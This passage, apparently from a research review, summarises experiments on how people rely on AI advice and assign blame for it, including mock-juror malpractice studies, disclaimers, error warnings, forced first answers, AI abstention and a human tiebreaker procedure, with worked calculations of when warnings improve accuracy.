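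On average, participants gave up one right answer for wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers, so they would have done better ignoring the AI. Those who said they understood how the AI worked were more likely to hold it responsible for the outcome. Those who held it responsible adopted more wrong advice, but in the researchers' model they were not significantly more likely to adopt right advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility toward the AI and so make people easier to mislead.

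The evidence that explanations led people to hold the AI responsible, and that this led them to adopt wrong advice, is weak. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and the correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, which could be due to chance in a group of 200. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was about the same. Participants also answered the questions about responsibility after the task, so they might have held the AI responsible because they had already adopted several of its answers.

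Human advisers may not relieve people of more responsibility than an AI does, even if people expect them to. Leib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people felt they shared as much responsibility with an AI adviser as with a human one. They also cite research by Aschauer and colleagues in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice.

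Regret shows a larger difference between human and AI advice. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) had 245 people in Britain imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who needed help with a market analysis. Depending on the version of the story, the employee noticed that either their colleagues or their manager usually asked a senior analyst or usually used an AI tool. The employee then asked the analyst or used the AI, and the client disliked the report. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

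| Source of help | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

People regretted using the AI more than they regretted asking the analyst, even where everyone else used AI, though the gap there was about half as large. Whether the custom came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference. Going against the custom added a good deal of regret for people who used the AI, but almost none for people who asked the analyst.

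People can regret a choice without feeling responsible for how it turned out, as when they take a train that breaks down. When participants explained their regret, many said that the analyst would have done better work, which is plausible for a senior colleague. Others wrote about blame. Kornowicz and colleagues report that participants blamed technology less than they blamed people. The researchers think this left those who had used the AI with more to regret. Participants hadn't made the choice themselves, so their answers may reflect how they think an employee in that position ought to feel.

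### How mock jurors judge doctors

In court, the AI's share of the blame has to go to someone who can be sued or fined. Leib and colleagues mention American lawyers whose reliance on AI led to fines of $1,000 to $15,000. In an American malpractice case, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice because it favours standard care.

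*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. American adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI in routine use at the hospital recommended either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a much higher one (4,500 mg). The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. The 1,356 participants who passed the comprehension checks then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

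Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
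|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the table, Americans in 2020 rated a doctor 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose it was. They rated a doctor only 0.7 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI agreed. A doctor is therefore safest accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care. Refusing an unusual recommendation gives no protection, because giving standard care then means going against the AI.

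By 2023, the AI's support added only 0.4 points to Americans' ratings. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as such tools became common, but it appears to have shrunk. Changes in the question's wording and in who took part may explain some of the drop. German physicians were the most lenient overall, and rated a doctor who accepted unusual advice as highly as one who accepted standard advice.

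These experiments measure how much responsibility people assign when given a legal instruction, not what a court would decide. Real jurors hear competing experts, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. All the participants judged the same cancer case and considered only the doctor's responsibility. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also affects the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers who make them.

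Neither experiment included a doctor working without an AI, but one by Bernstein and colleagues did. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), mock jurors considered cases such as that of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case description mentioned no AI, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

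How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, with 282 mock jurors. About 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors may have seen the second reading as a sign of care, although the radiologist missed the problem both times.

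### When AI advice protects people and when it exposes them

Some of these results suggest that AI advice reduces the blame placed on the person who decides, while others suggest that it increases it. Most of this conflict arises because the studies compared the advice with different things.

| Comparison | Effect on the decider | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed AI advice, compared with having no advice | Less blame | Leib and colleagues; Brown University (a small difference) |
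| Followed an AI, compared with following a human | Slightly more responsibility, same punishment | Leib and colleagues |
| Worked with an AI, compared with working with a colleague | More responsibility | Nyilasy and colleagues |
| Rejected AI advice, compared with having no advice | More blame | Brown University; Leib and colleagues |
| Rejected AI advice, compared with following it | Less reasonable | Tobia and colleagues; Tacconelli and colleagues |

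AI advice protects people from blame when they follow it, though perhaps a little less than human advice would, and exposes them to blame when they reject it and turn out to be wrong. This fits the behaviour of Kentucky's judges, who seem to have used the state's recommendations to shield themselves from blame. People therefore can't tell whether an advisory system will reduce their risk of blame without knowing how often they will disagree with it.

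The radiology figures allow a rough calculation. Let *s* be the share of the bleeds a radiologist misses that the AI had flagged. The average percentage of mock jurors who would side with the patient is then

50(1 − *s*) + 75*s*

which exceeds the 56% for a radiologist without AI once *s* is above about 0.24. If the AI had flagged more than a quarter of the bleeds that she still missed, each missed bleed would therefore be harder to defend than before. She might still be better off overall, because a good AI would also prevent some of the misses and the lawsuits that follow.

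Radiologists can't avoid this problem by accepting every flag, because many flags are false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which 10 show a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses the 90 false alarms and one of the real bleeds is right in 90 of the 91 cases where she overrules the AI. But the jury hears only about the case where the AI found the bleed and she dismissed it.

Jurors look less favorably on a radiologist who contradicted an AI than on one who never had one. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a health care journal, Bernstein suggests that inflated expectations of AI may explain why. Mock jurors who learned how often the AI made mistakes were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable.

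## Whether labels, warnings and design change the weight

Learning how often an AI makes mistakes changed how mock jurors judged the radiologist who used it. Many companies give users a vaguer warning, often a line under the chat window saying that the AI can make mistakes. Such a warning costs almost nothing and slows nobody down. Other remedies change the procedure, for instance by making people answer before they see the advice, and usually take more time or staff.

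### Calling advice optional

Few experiments seem to change only how a system labels its advice, for example by calling it a "suggestion" for some people and a "recommendation" for others, or by telling only some of them that they may ignore it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, leaves the wording of the recommendation to future work.

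Some people who relied heavily on AI in earlier studies knew they didn't have to. Colombatto and colleagues told everyone that they didn't have to look at the AI's plan, and Luettgau and colleagues told everyone to treat the chatbot's advice with caution. Because all participants within each study got the same instruction, we can't tell whether they would have relied on the AI even more without it.

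*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing the effect of wording. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were supposed to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. Some were given a language model's advice as an instruction, such as "you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the model had detected a risk of violence. Only one of the model's two versions favoured the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

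The table shows how much the model's advice to call the police multiplied the odds that people did so. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Participants | Model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Others | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Participants treated the groups alike without AI. When clinicians received instructions from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance when they received flags from the same model instead.

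Adam and colleagues conclude that a flag leaves people room to use their own judgment. But flagging also weakened the unbiased model's influence, and non-clinicians showed no clear sign of following either model's flags. Only the clinicians seemed to distinguish between the models, following the unbiased flags and ignoring the biased ones, possibly because the biased model called for the police implausibly often. The flags and instructions also differed in more than wording, because when the model favoured medical help, the instruction groups saw a recommendation for it while the flag groups saw nothing.

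### Disclaimers

*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) describes an ongoing experiment that directly tests a short disclaimer. People divide a portfolio among cash, bonds and shares after seeing a standard recommendation, with or without a note about its limits. The February 2026 draft labels its results as simulated placeholders, so it offers no evidence yet on whether the disclaimer matters.

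Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard questions from the law school admission test and two photographs of jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad. One group saw the plain advice. Other groups saw it with a permanent notice urging them to check it, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or rewritten as hints that implied an answer without stating it.

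These measures tended to reduce over-reliance, but people also made less use of good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. As with explanations, the reason may be that people can check an argument against the text of a logic question but cannot count jellybeans hidden behind others. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and the hints took people significantly longer to work through.

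*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems to slightly understate the disclaimer's effect on behaviour, since people followed less of the bad advice. But the measures mostly failed to improve people's ability to tell bad advice from good.

Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts and found no significant difference between disclaimers in small print, in bold and in a banner at the top. The ratings are a poor measure, though, because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer. One participant reported having more confidence in the AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations.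 If many people react this way, a disclaimer could increase reliance, but the study did not measure decisions.

### Warnings about AI error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested stronger messages in three experiments, using the tissue-sample task from their earlier work. The simulated AI was always wrong about one of six kinds of sample and right about the rest. All participants classified 60 samples with the AI, then 25 more alone.

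In the first experiment, 175 students learned either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares participants' errors on the samples the AI got wrong with their errors on the equally difficult samples it got right.

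| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where it was right | Later errors alone, on the first kind of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
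| 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning reduced errors by over a third on the samples the AI got wrong. Those samples were only a sixth of the total, so overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points. In the third experiment, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and people who received it still made eight times as many errors on the samples the AI got wrong as people who had no AI.

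Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still kept people from inheriting the AI's bias. Once everyone was working alone, people who had used the AI without a warning differed significantly from those who had never used it, while people who had been warned did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning made the difference. Similarly, in the first experiment, the "20% wrong" message did better than no information and the "80% correct" message did not, but the two messages did not differ significantly when compared directly.

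Judging by their errors, people who had been warned accepted correct advice about as often as people who hadn't. This is encouraging, but most of the samples were so easy that people barely needed the AI. Someone who distrusted a correct recommendation could look at the cells and reach the same answer. The samples in the second-to-last column were slightly harder, and people without AI got 13% of them wrong in the third experiment. Correct advice reduced this to 3% without a warning and 5% with one, so people who saw the warning kept most of the benefit. A warning could do more harm when people can't check the answer themselves.

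Knowing how often the AI is wrong does not seem to be enough to stop people from following its bad advice. Students who had no information about its accuracy estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups, but they followed its bad advice the most. The warnings that Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave about their biased autocomplete tool also failed, perhaps because people can't check an opinion on the death penalty against a correct answer, as they can with a tissue sample.

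### Answering first and other forced steps

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty judgments. Researchers who study AI advice call such steps cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them: having people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they asked. These steps reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did.

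People who answer before seeing the advice have a view of their own to compare with it, but they may then defend that view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which delaying the recommendation or asking for an answer first made people accept less advice, both right and wrong. This may partly explain why the clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues, who always answered first, rejected so much correct advice.

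Forcing steps do not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias participants took from the AI's recommendations, particularly among those who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective of these steps frustrating or cumbersome. The steps also take time. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people chose medications under time pressure. Those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering were faster than those who saw it afterwards, and about as accurate. If an employer requires a first answer, hurried staff may type anything to reach the recommendation, which would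 add the delay without the benefit.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also withhold its advice in some cases, which researchers call abstention. If it abstains when it is likely to be wrong, people see fewer bad suggestions. McLaughlin and Spiess recommend abstention in uncertain cases. But when Agarwal and colleagues withheld GPT-4o's uncertain estimates from fact-checkers, the fact-checkers' accuracy barely changed.

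Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, examined how abstention affects the way people treat the advice they still get. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. In each, two options were good and the others were clearly worse. Participants chose first and could then change their minds.

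One group got advice every time. The other learned that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be useful, and on two of the tasks it displayed "No advice available." The researchers picked those two tasks at random, which let them separate people's reactions to abstention from any improvement in the advice. Both groups received advice on the last two tasks. The table shows how often participants switched to the recommended option on those last two tasks, and how much mental effort they reported on a scale from 1 to 5. "Experts" are the roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

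| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: switched to the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others: switched to the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Experts: mental effort | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Others: mental effort | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Letting the AI abstain seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept its advice. Early on, about 60% of experts whose first answer was wrong accepted the advice, both when the AI always advised and when it sometimes abstained. Later, the rate was 41% when it always advised and 67% when it sometimes abstained. Among other participants who saw abstentions, the rate fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance.

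Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wears experts out because they have to reconcile every suggestion with their own opinion. In their analysis, however, mental effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance rose. The group that always got advice was also sometimes advised to swap one good option for another, which may have annoyed people who had already chosen well, but the researchers found no sign that disagreement with the AI caused the decline.

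The experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who think they know the subject. It could not measure the effect on over-reliance, because the advice was never wrong. Experts who accept more good advice might also accept more bad advice. A real system that abstains when unsure could increase this risk, because people may assume that any advice it does give is sound.

### Information without a recommendation

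Another approach is for the AI to organise the evidence without giving a verdict, so that people have to reach a conclusion themselves. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this on the treatment of badly injured children, where sorting the evidence is hard. Thirty-five clinicians watched short simulated cases under time pressure and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

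In some cases they had no help. In others, a display collected the child's vital signs and examination findings as they came in and marked the abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

Clinicians were right about 55% of the time without help and about two-thirds of the time with both information and recommendations. Information alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but it also wasn't significantly worse than information with a recommendation. There were too few clinicians to tell whether adding the recommendation helped. Neither display slowed them down.

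The recommendations came late enough that many clinicians had already made up their minds, and in about a third of decisions they had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had given before seeing a right recommendation, and abandoned 2 of the 31 right answers they had given before seeing a wrong one. They were therefore much more prone to under-reliance than to over-reliance, and removing the recommendations would have prevented very few errors while losing some useful corrections.

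Information can influence a decision even when it contains no instruction. Several clinicians worried about bias in the recommendations, but few worried about the summaries, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". A summary can still mislead by stressing the wrong finding or omitting one that nobody has checked yet. The researchers suggest that the display also show what information is missing.

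### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

All the measures so far leave one person to decide whether the AI is right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Julian Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; if not, a second person, who also works alone, decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The procedure reaches the right answer with probability

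*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. With *h* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.8, the result is about 83%. A single person taking advice would have to be unusually discerning to match that.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. They paired answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The table shows how often each method ended in the right answer after a disagreement with the AI.

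| | One person taking advice | Second person as tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Compared with giving people advice, the tiebreaker kept far more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones, because people and AI systems often get the same cases wrong. The procedure therefore reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was wrong. On those figures, it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. The overall gain was about 4.5 points, and ranged from 0.2 to 6.6.

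The main cost is paying a second person, whom the procedure required in 22% to 49% of cases. A clinic with 100 scans would pay for 122 to 149 readings. The people who received advice worked alone, so some of the gain may come from the second human opinion rather than from keeping the judgments separate. A clinic could reduce the cost by having junior staff judge every case and a senior colleague settle the disagreements. The least accurate people gained the most from the procedure, about 8 points compared with 2 for the most accurate.

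The procedure works badly when people's judgments are little better than chance. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right only 51% of the time, so their tiebreaks were nearly random, and in three of seven comparisons they would have done better with explained AI advice. No one in this research used the procedure live. It would change the first person's job considerably, because they could no longer overrule the AI without a colleague's support.

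### When relying less makes decisions worse

Berger and colleagues' figures also show that a warning or a forced step can lead to fewer correct decisions if it makes people more sceptical without making them more discerning. In 100 typical decisions from their data, a person and the AI disagree 34 times. The AI is right in 21 cases and the person in 13. If a warning lowered the share of suggestions that people accept by 10 percentage points, for right and wrong suggestions alike, they would reject 2.1 more right suggestions and 1.3 more wrong ones. They would therefore make 0.8 fewer correct decisions.

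More generally, let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, *r* the fall in acceptance of right suggestions and *w* the fall in acceptance of wrong ones. The change in accuracy, as a share of the disagreements, is

(1 − *q*)*w* − *qr*

If *r* and *w* are equal, the warning helps only when *q* is below one-half.

| Of 34 disagreements, the AI is right in | Correct decisions lost | Correct decisions gained | Net change |
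|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 17 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 2.1 | +0.8 |

In the first row, the warning would have to reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions at least 1.6 times as much as acceptance of right ones to avoid doing more harm than good. The warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment easily met that standard, because it had almost no effect where the AI was right. A warning that falls short could still be justified if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does twice as much harm, the warning in the first row prevents 2.6 units of harm and causes 2.1.

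An organisation can't work out *q* from the AI's overall accuracy. In these datasets the AI was right in 77% of all cases but in only 62% of disagreements, because people had already reached many of its right answers themselves. *q* also changes when the organisation replaces its model. A warning might help people using a system that is usually wrong when they disagree with it. If people responded in the same way to that warning on a system that is usually right in disagreements, it would make their decisions worse.
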